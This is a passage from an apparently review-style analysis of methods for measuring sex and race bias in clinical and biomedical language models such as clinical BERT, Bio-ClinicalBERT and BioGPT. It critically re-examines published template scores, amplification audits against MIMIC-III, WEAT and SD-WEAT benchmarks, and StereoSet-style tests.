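A total closer to zero means that the model assigns the shared words a higher probability when the sentence mentions that patient. The model never has to predict "woman" or "man," so the method avoids directly comparing how common those words are. The total is called a pseudo-log-likelihood because the model predicts each missing word from the words on both sides of it, so the total is not the log probability of the whole sentence. BioGPT can calculate that probability by predicting words from left to right.

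| Comparison | Higher raw probability | Higher pseudo-log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, by sex | Women (0.000086 against 0.000061) | Men (−64.1 against −65.1) |
| Coronary artery disease, by age | Young (0.0000073 against 0.0000042) | Old (−68.8 against −74.7) |
| Catheterization, by sex | Men (0.0000096 against 0.0000041) | Women (−80.6 against −80.9) |
| Catheterization, by race | White (0.000000091 against 0.000000025) | Black (−87.8 against −89.2) |

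Raw probabilities and pseudo-log-likelihood gave opposite results in all four comparisons. The models appeared to link heart disease with women under the first measure and with men under the second.

Part of the conflict may come from the missing prior. In a model whose probabilities were perfectly consistent, Bayes' rule would give

P(man | disease) / P(man) = P(disease | man) / P(disease)

The left side is Kurita's ratio, which tests the patient word, and the right side tests the disease word. Because the two sides are equal, both tests would give the same answer about whether the disease is associated more with men or with women. Kim and colleagues' raw probability leaves out P(man), so it can favor whichever patient word is more common. Even with P(man) included, the two tests might conflict in a real BERT model, because its training doesn't force its predictions for different gaps to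 be consistent. Pseudo-log-likelihood also counts ordinary words such as "has," which carry little information about the disease.

The small numbers are another reason for caution. All the raw probabilities are below 1 in 10,000, so the models would almost never choose any of these words. On catheterization, the pseudo-log-likelihoods for women and men differ by 0.23 in totals of about 80. Kim and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of how much the results vary with wording, so we can't tell whether such a gap would persist if the sentences were rephrased. They also give one figure per group without separating "has" from "does not have." If a model favored "man" equally in both sentences, it would be linking men with discussion of heart disease, not with having it.

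The largest gap, 5.9 points in favor of older patients with heart disease, is the most likely to be real. It is also the least suggestive of bias, because coronary artery disease is more common in older people.

Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend using more than one metric, but a second metric helps only if researchers know what each one measures and can explain any conflict between their results.

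### Mental illness and a comparison with other illnesses

In *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) tested three models: RoBERTa, a general model based on BERT's design; MentalRoBERTa, trained on Reddit posts about mental health; and Clinical-Longformer. Their prompts covered three stages of care, with wording such as "____ has depression," "____ is looking for a therapist for depression" and "____ takes medication for depression." They repeated each prompt with 11 mental health conditions and, for comparison, with 11 other common conditions, including cancer, stroke and diabetes.

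For each blank, they separately added up the probabilities of male, female and gender-neutral words. They counted pronouns, first names and nouns such as "mother", and ignored any word with a probability of 1% or less.

In the mental health prompts, RoBERTa gave female words a probability of 32% and male words 19%. This 13-point gap shrank to 4 points for the other conditions, so most of it was specific to mental health. MentalRoBERTa also gave female words a higher probability in the mental health prompts, but by only 5 points. In both models, the gap widened as the prompts moved from having a diagnosis to getting treatment.

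Clinical-Longformer, the only one of the three trained on hospital notes, favored male words. It gave them 14% and female words 10% for mental health conditions, and 14% and 9% for other conditions. Because the gap was nearly the same for both, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model favors male words in general, not specifically for mental illness. It gave 60% to words that specify no gender, often "patient."

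Zhang and colleagues' prior corrects for a preference for male words in a given sentence pattern, but not for one that appears whenever the sentence names an illness. Seven of their eight topics shifted toward men, which could reflect a general link between illness and men in the notes. Mental illness had the smallest of those seven shifts, at 1.4, compared with 2.9 for diabetes and 6.4 for HIV, so their clinical BERT linked it with men only weakly relative to other illnesses.

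Lin and colleagues also turned a standard psychology questionnaire on stigma into prompts such as "I feel much sympathy for a ____ with schizophrenia." All three models gave women higher probabilities than men in sentences about helping, or not avoiding, a person with a mental illness. Clinical-Longformer gave women 9% and men 5% for helping, and women 20% and men 12% for not avoiding. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype that people help men with mental illness less and avoid them more.

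MentalRoBERTa also favored women in sentences expressing anger toward a person with a mental illness, by 25% to 14%. The model may therefore simply link women with sentences about feelings toward someone who is ill, whether kind or hostile. The results are consistent with both this explanation and the previous one.

It is also unclear what the right preference would be. Doctors diagnose mental health conditions more often in women, partly because men are less likely to seek help, so the recorded rates may not reflect how common the conditions are in each sex, as with heart disease. Lin and colleagues warn against using their test to choose between models, because it doesn't examine what happens when a model performs a task.

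### Rewording the sentence

All these studies assume that a template measures a stable property of the model. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested that assumption on Kurita and colleagues' template, "[person] is [trait]." They wrote four new versions with roughly the same meaning and had language researchers review them. For each version, they calculated RoBERTa's log probability bias score for a long list of traits and counted how many traits leaned male.

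| Wording | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| "is" (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "was" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "can be described as" | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of the four new wordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

Changing "is" to "was" in the test sentences made the same model switch from mostly linking traits with women to mostly linking them with men. Seshadri and colleagues found the same instability in other tests. When they reworded sentences for a program that rates emotion in text, 13 of 40 new versions changed the conclusion about which sex, if either, the program favored.

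The percentages may exaggerate the problem somewhat. A trait counts as leaning male if its score is even slightly above zero, so a small change in wording could move many traits across the line at once. But if many scores are so close to zero that a change of tense reverses them, the associations were weak in the first place.

Results depend on the model as well as the wording. Using the original template, Kurita and colleagues found that 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative traits leaned male in BERT. Seshadri and colleagues got about 21% with the same sentence in RoBERTa. A result from one masked model is a poor guide to another, even when their designs are closely related.

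Template sentences can also give different results from ordinary writing. In *Mind Your Bias* (2022), one log probability bias score for BERT was 0.09 with templates and 0.20 with Reddit comments. An embedding-based score on another test fell from 0.68 to 0.07. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by adapting their sentences from real notes. Kim and colleagues used prompts that are less like clinical writing, and they acknowledge that different prompts could change their results. Lin and colleagues tried several paraphrases of each prompt, but list their small, handwritten set of prompts as a limitation.

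### Accounting for differences between templates

The simplest response is to use more templates and average the results. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) does this for occupations by adding variations to Kurita's template. An average is more stable than the result from a single template, but it can hide opposite results from different templates.

Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, use a statistical method called a mixed model. It divides the variation in Kurita-style scores into several parts:

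score = average + effect of sex + effect of template + effect of trait word + remaining variation

The method treats the templates as a sample from all the sentences a researcher could have written, so an unusual template has less influence on the estimated effect of sex. It also gives more weight to sentences that are more predictable to the model. For example, "She is a considerate person" is far more predictable to BERT than "She is a concerned person," although both come from the same template.

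Shrestha and colleagues then measure how much of the variation in scores sex accounts for. They count a model as unbiased if the figure is below 1%, even when the difference is statistically significant. They reanalyzed an earlier study of 104 nouns, such as "chef" and "patient," and confirmed that BERT favored men, but sex accounted for only 6% of the variation, which they class as a small effect. In RoBERTa they found no bias in any of the nine categories of CrowS-Pairs, the sentence-pair dataset from which Kim and colleagues took pseudo-log-likelihood. The CrowS-Pairs paper had reported bias there without testing for significance or measuring the size of the effect.

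One of their checks shows why a test needs contrasting sentences. A large version of RoBERTa appeared to favor women in seven of nine groups of traits when the researchers tested only positive traits such as "calm." The apparent bias disappeared in six of those seven groups when they added negative traits. "Has" and "does not have" could provide a similar contrast in a medical test, if researchers reported the results for each separately.

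The choice of templates still mattered. A large version of BERT showed no bias in sentences containing the word "personality", but it showed a preference for men in all nine groups of traits when the sentences left that word out. A mixed model can account for variation among the chosen templates, but it can't correct a poor choice of templates. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) points out that template scores alone also can't measure how a cue such as "she" changes a language model's internal representation of gender.

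A mixed-effects model suits clinical templates well because the disease, the shorthand and the patient's stated age vary systematically. It would treat Zhang and colleagues' 18,000 sentences about heart disease as repeated measurements of a much smaller number of wordings, and could show whether the shift toward men appears across most of those wordings or comes from only a few.

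## Whether a model copies its training notes or exaggerates them

Zhang and colleagues' template scores don't show whether the MIMIC-III notes account for all of their clinical BERT's shift toward words for men. A model reflects its training text if it reproduces a difference between groups at the same size as in the text. It amplifies the difference if the gap is larger in the model than in the text, including when the text has no gap.

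Suppose 60% of the patients described in the training notes as having a disease are men. A model that gives male words 60% of the probability in that context reflects the notes, and one that gives them 75% amplifies the pattern. A model could also weaken the pattern, at 53%, or reverse it, at 40%. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), which tested image classifiers, uses a measure that is zero when predictions are exactly as biased as the training labels, positive when they amplify the bias, and negative when they dampen it.

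To tell whether a model copies the bias in its training notes or exaggerates it, a researcher has to measure the same thing in the notes and in the model. The measure also has to account for the size of each group. For example, if 56% of the patients in a hospital unit are men, a disease whose patients are 56% male has no particular link with men. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) found that an influential earlier measure did not account for group size.

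### Hypertension in the population, the notes and the model

Hypertension is about equally common in men and women in the general population, but 55.8% of the MIMIC-III patients labeled with it are men. Naming hypertension raised the clinical BERT's ratio of male to female words 2.3-fold. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a shift toward the majority sex in the training data, and they give hypertension as an example of an unwanted association that a model can learn from notes.

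The male majority among these patients can't explain the shift, however. Men make up 56.1% of the 30,598 records in Zhang and colleagues' larger cohort, so hypertension is no more male than intensive care in general. Because their score corrects for the prior, naming hypertension should have left the ratio almost unchanged if the model had simply learned the mix of patients:

expected shift = (55.8 / 44.2) / (56.1 / 43.9) ≈ 0.99

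The table applies the same calculation, which is not in the paper, to all eight topics. A shift above 1 is toward men.

| Topic | Men among patients with the label | Shift expected from the patient mix | Shift in clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 57.4% | 1.06 | 1.7 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | 1.11 | 1.9 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | 1.01 | 2.9 |
| "Do not resuscitate" | 51.9% | 0.85 | 2.1 |
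| Pain relief | 56.9% | 1.03 | 0.8 |
| HIV | 64.6% | 1.43 | 6.4 |
| Hypertension | 55.8% | 0.99 | 2.3 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | 0.73 | 1.4 |

In seven of the eight topics, the model moved further toward men than the mix of male and female patients would predict. It moved toward men even for mental illness, where most of the patients are women.

The two columns of shifts don't measure quite the same thing, so what looks like amplification may not be. Zhang and colleagues counted patients, while the model learned from sentences. If doctors wrote "man" or "he" near "htn" (hypertension) more often than "woman" or "she," the model could have moved away from the patient mix while copying the sentences faithfully. A general link between illness and men in the notes, like the one Lin and colleagues found in Clinical-Longformer, would also push all the topics in the same direction. Deciding between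 these explanations would require counting the sex words near each condition in the notes, and Zhang and colleagues don't report those counts.

### An audit of Bio-ClinicalBERT

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) compared Bio-ClinicalBERT's predictions with word frequencies in MIMIC-III. Soetan took 98 sentences about patients' behavior from discharge summaries and caregiver notes, and inserted one of eight descriptions, each combining white, Black, Hispanic or Asian with male or female. For example, "The patient requested not to unwrap" became "The black male patient requested not to unwrap."

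Soetan then hid the word of interest and recorded the model's probability for it, using "white male" as the reference. The words fell into three categories:

- behavior, such as "agitated," "confused" and "difficult"
- evaluation, namely "cooperative," "compliance," "refused" and "refusing"
- agency, meaning how far the sentence presents the patient as making decisions: "refused," "declined," "requested," "agreed," "responded" and "presented"

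Seventeen differences from white men were statistically significant, and all remained so after correction for testing many words. The model gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black men and Black women, and these were the strongest results (p from 0.0001 to 0.002). It gave "requested" a higher probability for Asian women. It gave "refused" a lower probability for Black women, Hispanic men and white women.

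Soetan also calculated how often each word appears per 10,000 tokens in each racial group's notes. Soetan called a finding a reflection if the model and the notes differed from the white reference in the same direction, and a contradiction otherwise.

| Word | Rate in white patients' notes | Rate in Black patients' notes | Significant results for Black patients, against white men |
|---|---|---|---|
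| "requested" | 4.49 | 8.46 | Lower for men and women |
| "agreed" | 5.17 | 5.38 | Lower for men and women |
| "declined" | 5.96 | 8.46 | Lower for men and women |
| "refused" | 7.75 | 15.38 | Lower for women |
| "agitated" | 4.38 | 4.62 | Lower for men and women |
| "presented" | 41.91 | 50.77 | Higher for women |

Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) contradicted the notes, including 12 of 15 for Black patients and 7 of 8 for agency words. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of this bias itself rather than inheriting it from the notes. If so, rebalancing the training data would probably not be enough to remove it.

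### Recounting the contradictions

The paper lists 17 significant findings but classifies 32, and its appendix largely explains the difference. Eight of the 32 are the significant results for agency words. Another 12 compare four evaluation words in three racial groups and were included whether or not they were significant. Nine of these 12 concern "cooperative," "compliance" and "refusing," none of which produced a significant result. The paper doesn't list the remaining 12 of the 32, but the totals for each group are consistent with four more words compared in the same three groups.

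Even if all 32 findings were significant, the count would be weak evidence. If the model's shifts were unrelated to the word frequencies, the two would differ in direction about half the time, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 in about 11% of cases (two-sided binomial test, p ≈ 0.11). This calculation, which is not in Soetan's paper, assumes that the 32 findings are independent, but they are not.

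Contradictions are more frequent when only the significant findings are counted. One of these 17 findings compares white women with white men, so it can't be checked against word frequencies by race. Of the other 16, 13 contradict the notes. But Soetan compared the findings for Black men and Black women with the same word frequencies for all Black patients, so the 16 findings cover only 11 combinations of word and race. Nine of the 11 contradict the notes (p ≈ 0.07 by the same test).

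Those nine contradictions rest on very few words. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a whole multiple of 4.17, and every rate for Asian patients is a whole multiple of 4.76. These multiples would arise from samples of about 2,400 and 2,100 tokens, each shorter than two average discharge summaries, though they would also fit percentages of 24 and 21 notes. One occurrence more or fewer would reverse five of the nine. For example, "requested" has a rate of zero for Asian patients, and a single occurrence would raise it to 4.76, above the rate for white patients. The rate of "agreed" for Black patients fits seven occurrences, and six would put it below the white rate. The four that would not reverse are "requested," "declined" and "refused" for Black patients and "refused" for Hispanic patients.

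The model's side of the comparison also rests on few sentences. The reported test statistics imply about 13 sentences for "requested," 9 for "agitated" and 5 for "confused," rather than 98 for each word.

The baseline would be flawed even with a larger sample. Soetan used the hospital's administrative tables to assign each note to a racial group, but the model saw only the text. If a nurse writes "pt requested water" in a Black patient's chart and doesn't mention race, the sentence raises the frequency of "requested" for Black patients without teaching the model to connect "requested" with "black." Most sentences in the notes may be like this. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) found a racial term within 50 words of only about 8% of disease mentions in web text. Soetan acknowledges that the audit uses overall word frequencies rather than frequencies in context,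 and that phrases like "black male patient" may be rare in the notes.

A model can seem to exaggerate its training data when the test prompts differ from that data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared the sex ratio in generated pictures with the ratio in the training pictures. When the prompts repeated the training captions word for word, average amplification fell to 0.68%, so the model was mostly copying its data. An equivalent test of Bio-ClinicalBERT would collect the sentences in MIMIC-III that mention a patient's race, count the behavior words in them, then hide those words and compare the model's predictions with the counts.

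Soetan's method also can't detect amplification in its usual sense. It compares only the direction of differences, so a model that turned a small difference in the notes into a huge one in the same direction would count as reflecting them. The contradictions it finds are reversals rather than exaggerations. For example, "refused" is about twice as frequent in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, but the model made the word less likely for Black women.

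A contradiction also doesn't prove that the model created the association, which could come from text used in earlier stages of training. Soetan checked only MIMIC-III. The audit gives some reason to think that the model's predictions don't follow each group's word frequencies, but it doesn't show where those predictions come from.

### Comparing training text, model and real disease rates

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) were better able to compare models with their training text. They tested two families of autoregressive models, Pythia and Mamba, trained only on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. They counted how often 89 diseases appear in the Pile near words for six racial and three gender groups. To find how each model ranked the groups for a disease, they averaged its scores for sentences built from ten templates, such as "[Disease]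 patients are usually [group] in America." They also had US prevalence figures for 15 of the diseases.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of groups:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. The models' rankings usually matched the Pile more closely than real prevalence, especially for gender, so the models seem to have learned something from their training text.

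The models' demographic rankings often differed from those in the Pile. The Pile mentioned White people more often than any other racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models often ranked Black patients first. Indigenous people were the second least mentioned group in the Pile for 86 diseases, but the models nearly always put Hispanic people in that position. Larger models also followed the Pile's gender ranking less closely than smaller ones did.

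Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. Chen and colleagues did not separate "white" in "white patient" from "white" in "white blood cells," because doing so across the whole Pile would have taken too much computing. They also ranked groups by raw counts in the Pile, which are higher for larger populations, but by rates per 10,000 people for real disease. White Americans can therefore rank first in the Pile but not in real disease rates, even if the text is unbiased.

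The model scores also lack Kurita and colleagues' correction for how likely a word is to begin with. In English, Llama 3, a newer model from Meta, ranked Asian patients first for all 89 diseases, including hypertension, for which Asian people rank last of five groups in the US figures. In French, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked Black patients first for all 89. Because the top group was the same for every disease but changed with the language, the rankings are more likely to reflect the wording than medicine.

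Further training on medical text did not make the rankings match real prevalence. For race, tau went from −0.17 in Llama 2 to −0.14 in Meditron, its medical version, and from −0.20 in Mistral to −0.05 in BioMistral.

### Exaggeration in newer models

Several later studies asked large models to invent patients and counted the results. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 write 1,000 cases of hypertension, and 88% of the patients were men, compared with about 49% in reality. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions and women in the other 4. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 36,000 cases from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before they answer. Both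 consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex has the condition more often, and neither represented patients more accurately than GPT-4 had.

Models can also shrink real differences. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models answer a depression questionnaire as patients of different backgrounds. Two narrowed the real gap in scores between Black and white Americans, and the other two flattened or reversed it.

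All three studies compare models with the population, so they can't separate amplification from faithful copying of skewed text. Hansen and colleagues came closer to separating them by also counting mentions of demographic groups near disease names in web text similar to what such models learn from. Black patients were somewhat overrepresented near "hypertension" in the text and far more so in GPT-4's cases, which is consistent with amplification. For tuberculosis, GPT-4 overrepresented Hispanic patients although the text underrepresented them. GPT-4's training text is secret, so the web text is only a stand-in.

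The way a program uses a model can also cause amplification. Docking and colleagues suggest that models may describe the typical patient each time instead of producing a representative sample. If a model correctly estimated that 56% of patients with a condition were men but always wrote about the most likely patient, every patient it described would be a man. The same would happen if a program kept only a BERT model's most probable word for each blank, even if the model's probabilities matched the notes exactly.

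## Tests of BioGPT and of word embeddings

BioGPT can't fill in blanks as BERT does, so researchers test it either by comparing the probabilities it gives to whole sentences that differ only in the patient's group, or by measuring how close its embeddings of demographic words are to its embeddings of diseases. Only two published studies appear to have tested BioGPT directly for demographic bias, one by each method, and neither had the model perform a clinical task.

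### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is based on the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment in which people sort words as quickly as they can. People are much faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) replaced reaction time with the similarity between word embeddings, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

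A medical version of the test needs two lists of conditions, X and Y, and two lists of demographic words, such as male and female words. For each condition w, a program calculates

s(w) = average cosine between w and the male words − average cosine between w and the female words

A positive value means that the condition is closer to the male words. The effect size, d, then compares the two lists:

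d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both lists

The similarities in this example are invented:

| Condition | List | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | X | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hemophilia | X | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ovarian cancer | Y | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Osteoporosis | Y | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

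The averages are 0.15 for X and −0.15 for Y, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.158, so d = 0.30 / 0.158 ≈ 1.9, out of a maximum of 2.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so d would still be 1.9 if every s in the table were a hundred times smaller. A high score means the demographic words separate the two lists cleanly, even if the differences in similarity are tiny.

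*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out that a large effect size can also be an artifact of how a model's embeddings are spread out. WEAT therefore includes a significance test that shuffles the conditions between the lists and counts how often the new split gives a larger difference than the original. This test is weaker when the lists are short. For example, four conditions can be split into two pairs in only six ways, counting which pair goes in which list, so a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in six.

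Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe, an older program that gives each word one fixed embedding. Using 25 flowers and 25 insects, they got an effect size of 1.50. They warned that their P values differ in meaning from those in psychology experiments, because WEAT samples words rather than people. A low P value therefore does not indicate how much the result would vary if someone trained the model again.

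WEAT results call for caution for two more reasons. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. According to *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023), WEAT's design also assumes fixed embeddings like GloVe's. BERT and BioGPT instead compute a new embedding for each context. This mismatch may be why the embedding test that Kurita and colleagues tried on BERT missed associations that their probability score detected.

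### Random draws of demographic words

WEAT compares two groups at a time, which is awkward for race. Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, proposed a variant called SD-WEAT that accepts any number of groups:

1. Put all the demographic words into one pool.
2. Draw four words at random and split them into two pairs.
3. Calculate the WEAT effect size, using the two pairs in place of the male and female lists.
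4. Repeat until there are 100 effect sizes, and take their standard deviation.

SD-WEAT = standard deviation of (d₁, d₂, …, d₁₀₀)

If a draw puts "man" and "he" against "woman" and "she," the conditions in the example above give a large positive effect, and the opposite draw gives an equally large negative one. The average over many draws is therefore close to zero, but the spread is wide. If the demographic words had no consistent relation to the conditions, the effects would tend to be small and the spread narrow.

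The method has two weaknesses. The score has no direction, so a model that linked prostate cancer with women and ovarian cancer with men would score as high as one that linked them correctly. The score also picks up differences between words that have nothing to do with sex. With eight male and eight female words in the pool, only about 14% of draws compare two male words with two female words. In about 36%, both pairs have the same mix of sexes, as in "he" and "sister" against "man" and "her." Any effect in those draws must come from something other than sex, such as the difference between pronouns and nouns.

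To judge significance, Gray and colleagues repeat the procedure with random words from GloVe's dictionary in place of the demographic words. They run 10,000 such tests in 100 groups of 100, which gives 100 random-word scores, and calculate

z = (SD-WEAT score − average random-word score) / standard deviation of the random-word scores

A significant result means that the demographic words separate the conditions more than arbitrary words do.

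On GloVe, SD-WEAT scores correlated with WEAT scores at 0.786 over ten standard tests. The two methods agreed much less on BERT, SciBERT and BioBERT. Over the same ten tests, WEAT gave five significant results for these three models and SD-WEAT gave two, with no overlap. For example, BioBERT linked flowers with pleasant words under WEAT (P = 0.003) but not under SD-WEAT (P = 0.97). Gray and colleagues also trained several kinds of model nine times each and found that SD-WEAT scores varied less between runs than WEAT scores, but this doesn't show which method is right when they disagree.

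### Seven medical benchmarks

Gray and Wu applied SD-WEAT to medicine with seven benchmarks, each made of two lists of conditions and a pool of demographic words. Three benchmarks group diseases by sex ratio. The most lopsided set has ratios of at least 99 to 1 and includes testicular and ovarian cancer. A broader set adds conditions with ratios of at least 3 to 1, such as color blindness and osteoporosis. The neutral set has ratios of at most 1.25 to 1 and includes conditions such as meningitis and hemorrhoids, for which a link with either sex would be unwarranted. A fourth benchmark covers side effects that one sex reports more often.

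Two benchmarks concern ethnicity. One compares inherited diseases of Finns with those of Ashkenazi Jews. The other sorts conditions by whether the rate among Black or Hispanic Americans exceeds the white rate by more, and its pool contains words for all three groups. The last benchmark, a control, pairs the most sex-specific diseases with words for race.

The table gives the scores for BERT, BioBERT, BioGPT and GPT-2, the general model whose design BioGPT copies. P values are in parentheses.

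| Benchmark | Conditions per list | BERT | BioBERT | GPT-2 | BioGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex ratio at least 99:1 | 6 | 0.537 (0.188) | 0.727* (0.003) | 0.449* (<0.001) | 0.912* (<0.001) |
| Sex ratio at least 3:1 | 11 | 0.555* (<0.001) | 0.608* (<0.001) | 0.248 (0.359) | 0.596* (<0.001) |
| Sex ratio at most 1.25:1 | 5 | 0.938 (0.113) | 0.558 (0.956) | 0.588 (0.934) | 0.447* (0.012) |
| Drug side effects by sex | 10 | 0.264 (0.968) | 0.603 (0.094) | 0.477* (0.042) | 0.341 (0.999) |
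| Finnish and Ashkenazi diseases | 5 | 0.343 (0.112) | 0.844* (0.004) | 0.626 (0.734) | 0.647 (0.662) |
| Black and Hispanic disparities | 4 | 0.637 (0.284) | 0.868* (<0.001) | 0.421 (0.999) | 0.823 (0.190) |
| Control: sex-specific diseases, words for race | 6 | 0.700* (<0.001) | 0.652 (0.339) | 0.394 (0.427) | 0.466 (0.999) |

\* Significant at P < 0.05.

BioGPT's scores were significant on all three sex-ratio sets, including the neutral one, but on neither ethnicity set. BioBERT's scores were significant on both ethnicity sets and on the two sex-ratio sets where a link is warranted, but not on the neutral set. Gray and Wu conclude that models trained on biomedical text capture sex and ethnic disparities better than general models do, but BioGPT's results support this only for sex.

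### Why 0.447 is significant and 0.938 is not

On the neutral set, BERT's score was more than twice BioGPT's, but only BioGPT's was significant. This is possible because each score has its own random-word baseline, which depends on the model and the conditions. The models therefore can't be ranked by the size of their scores. For example, LegalBERT, a BERT model trained on legal documents, and BERT had nearly the same score on the Finnish and Ashkenazi set (0.348 and 0.343), but only LegalBERT's was significant (P < 0.001, compared with P = 0.112 for BERT).

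The P values allow a rough estimate of the baselines. If the random-word effects followed a normal distribution, the standard deviation of 100 of them would typically vary by about 7% from group to group, and a score would need to be about 12% above the random-word average to count as significant. On the neutral set, BERT's baseline would be about 0.86 and BioGPT's about 0.39, so BERT's score would be 9% above its baseline and BioGPT's 16% above. These estimates are not in Gray and Wu's paper and depend on assuming normality, but they suggest that the two models differ much less than a reader might infer from the asterisk.

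BioGPT's result on the neutral set is also weak given the number of tests. Six models and seven benchmarks make 42 tests, so about two would fall below P = 0.05 by chance alone. Correcting only for BioGPT's own seven tests would lower the threshold to about 0.007, so the neutral-set result (P = 0.012) would no longer be significant. Its results on the two lopsided sets would remain significant. Gray and Wu attribute GPT-2's result on side effects (P = 0.042) to noise, and noise could also explain BioGPT's result on the neutral set.

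BERT's significant score on the control is another reason for doubt, because the racial words should have no particular relation to whether a cancer affects men or women. Gray and Wu suggest that BERT may not capture what the terms mean. However, when they ran ordinary WEAT on each pair of racial groups, they found no significant link in BERT or the three other models they checked, so SD-WEAT may produce false positives.

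It's also unclear which words are responsible. Gray and Wu added 16 unrelated words, such as "rock" and "book," to the sex-ratio benchmarks and measured each word's average effect. In BioBERT, words such as "woman," "she" and "her" had the largest effects on female-linked conditions, which supports their reading of the lopsided sets. On the neutral set, "book" stood out. They report this check only for BioBERT, so readers can't tell whether sex words or one odd condition produced BioGPT's result. Each list has only five conditions, so a single odd one could have been enough to produce it.

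The ethnicity results are just as hard to interpret. BioGPT scored 0.823 on the Black and Hispanic set, close to BioBERT's 0.868, and its P value of 0.190 is not evidence that it lacks racial associations. LegalBERT had significant scores on both ethnicity sets without any medical training, so a significant score doesn't require medical knowledge. The word lists may add to the difficulty, because "Black" and "white" are also colors and one of the conditions is vitiligo, in which patches of skin lose their color.

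Gray and Wu could include only conditions in GloVe's dictionary, which ruled out many rare diseases and kept the lists short. They averaged the embeddings of all the fragments in a term, so the embeddings of four cancers in the most lopsided set all include the word "cancer," and a rare disease's embedding may be an average of meaningless fragments. Above all, the test uses isolated words, not sentences describing a patient or symptoms. BioGPT's embedding for "hemorrhoids" could be slightly closer to "man" than to "woman" without changing any prediction it makes about a patient.

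### The stereotype score

Comparing whole sentences avoids the problem of isolated words. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, asked crowdworkers to write sets of three options, one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. For "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys," the first two options were "soft" and "determined," and the third was "fish." The stereotype score is the percentage of sets in which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one:

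stereotype score = 100 × (stereotyped choices / all choices)

The score is the percentage of cases in which the model chose the stereotype. A model with no overall preference scores 50, and a lower score means that the model chose against the stereotype more often than not.

A model that chose at random would also score 50, so Nadeem and colleagues added a language modeling score, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the senseless one. They then combined the two:

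combined score = language modeling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A perfect model gets 100, a random one 50 and a completely stereotyped one 0.

*Assessing gender bias in medical and scientific masked language models with StereoSet* (Robinson, 2021) applied the test to medical models. According to a later survey, *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), these models did worse than general models in almost every category. The exception was SciBERT, which scored 55 on race against BERT's 53. The survey describes a scale on which 100 means little or no bias, which matches StereoSet's combined score. If these are combined scores, part of the gap may reflect poor everyday English. StereoSet's sentences are about housekeepers and tennis players, and a model trained on medical papers could lose points on them without showing stronger stereotypes. For example, a model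 with a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 64 if its language modeling score is 80, but only 56 if its language modeling score is 70.

### BiasTestGPT

The stereotype score can also be calculated for BioGPT by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) used it in *BiasTestGPT* to test ten models, including BioGPT and Bio-ClinicalBERT. They had ChatGPT write sentences that combined a word for a social group with an attribute, then rewrite each sentence with the contrasting group. One sentence describes an African American man smoking a cigarette. If a model assigns this sentence a higher probability than the same sentence about a European American man, the choice counts as stereotyped.

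Most of their 17 comparisons came from earlier work on names, jobs and school subjects. They added four about health:

| Groups | Stereotyped attributes of the first group | Contrasting attributes | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Caregiving, such as "empathy" and "bedside manner" | Expertise, such as "diagnosis" and "leadership" | 320 |
| Infants and adults | Postponing vaccination | Getting vaccinated | 280 |
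| Hispanic and white people | Skipping treatment | Following treatment | 120 |
| African Americans and European Americans | Drinking and smoking | Exercise and a healthy diet | 240 |

Only the last two concern racial stereotypes of patients. The first is mainly about clinicians, and Kocielnik and colleagues developed it in conversation with ChatGPT. The one on vaccination reflects parents' hesitancy about vaccinating young children.

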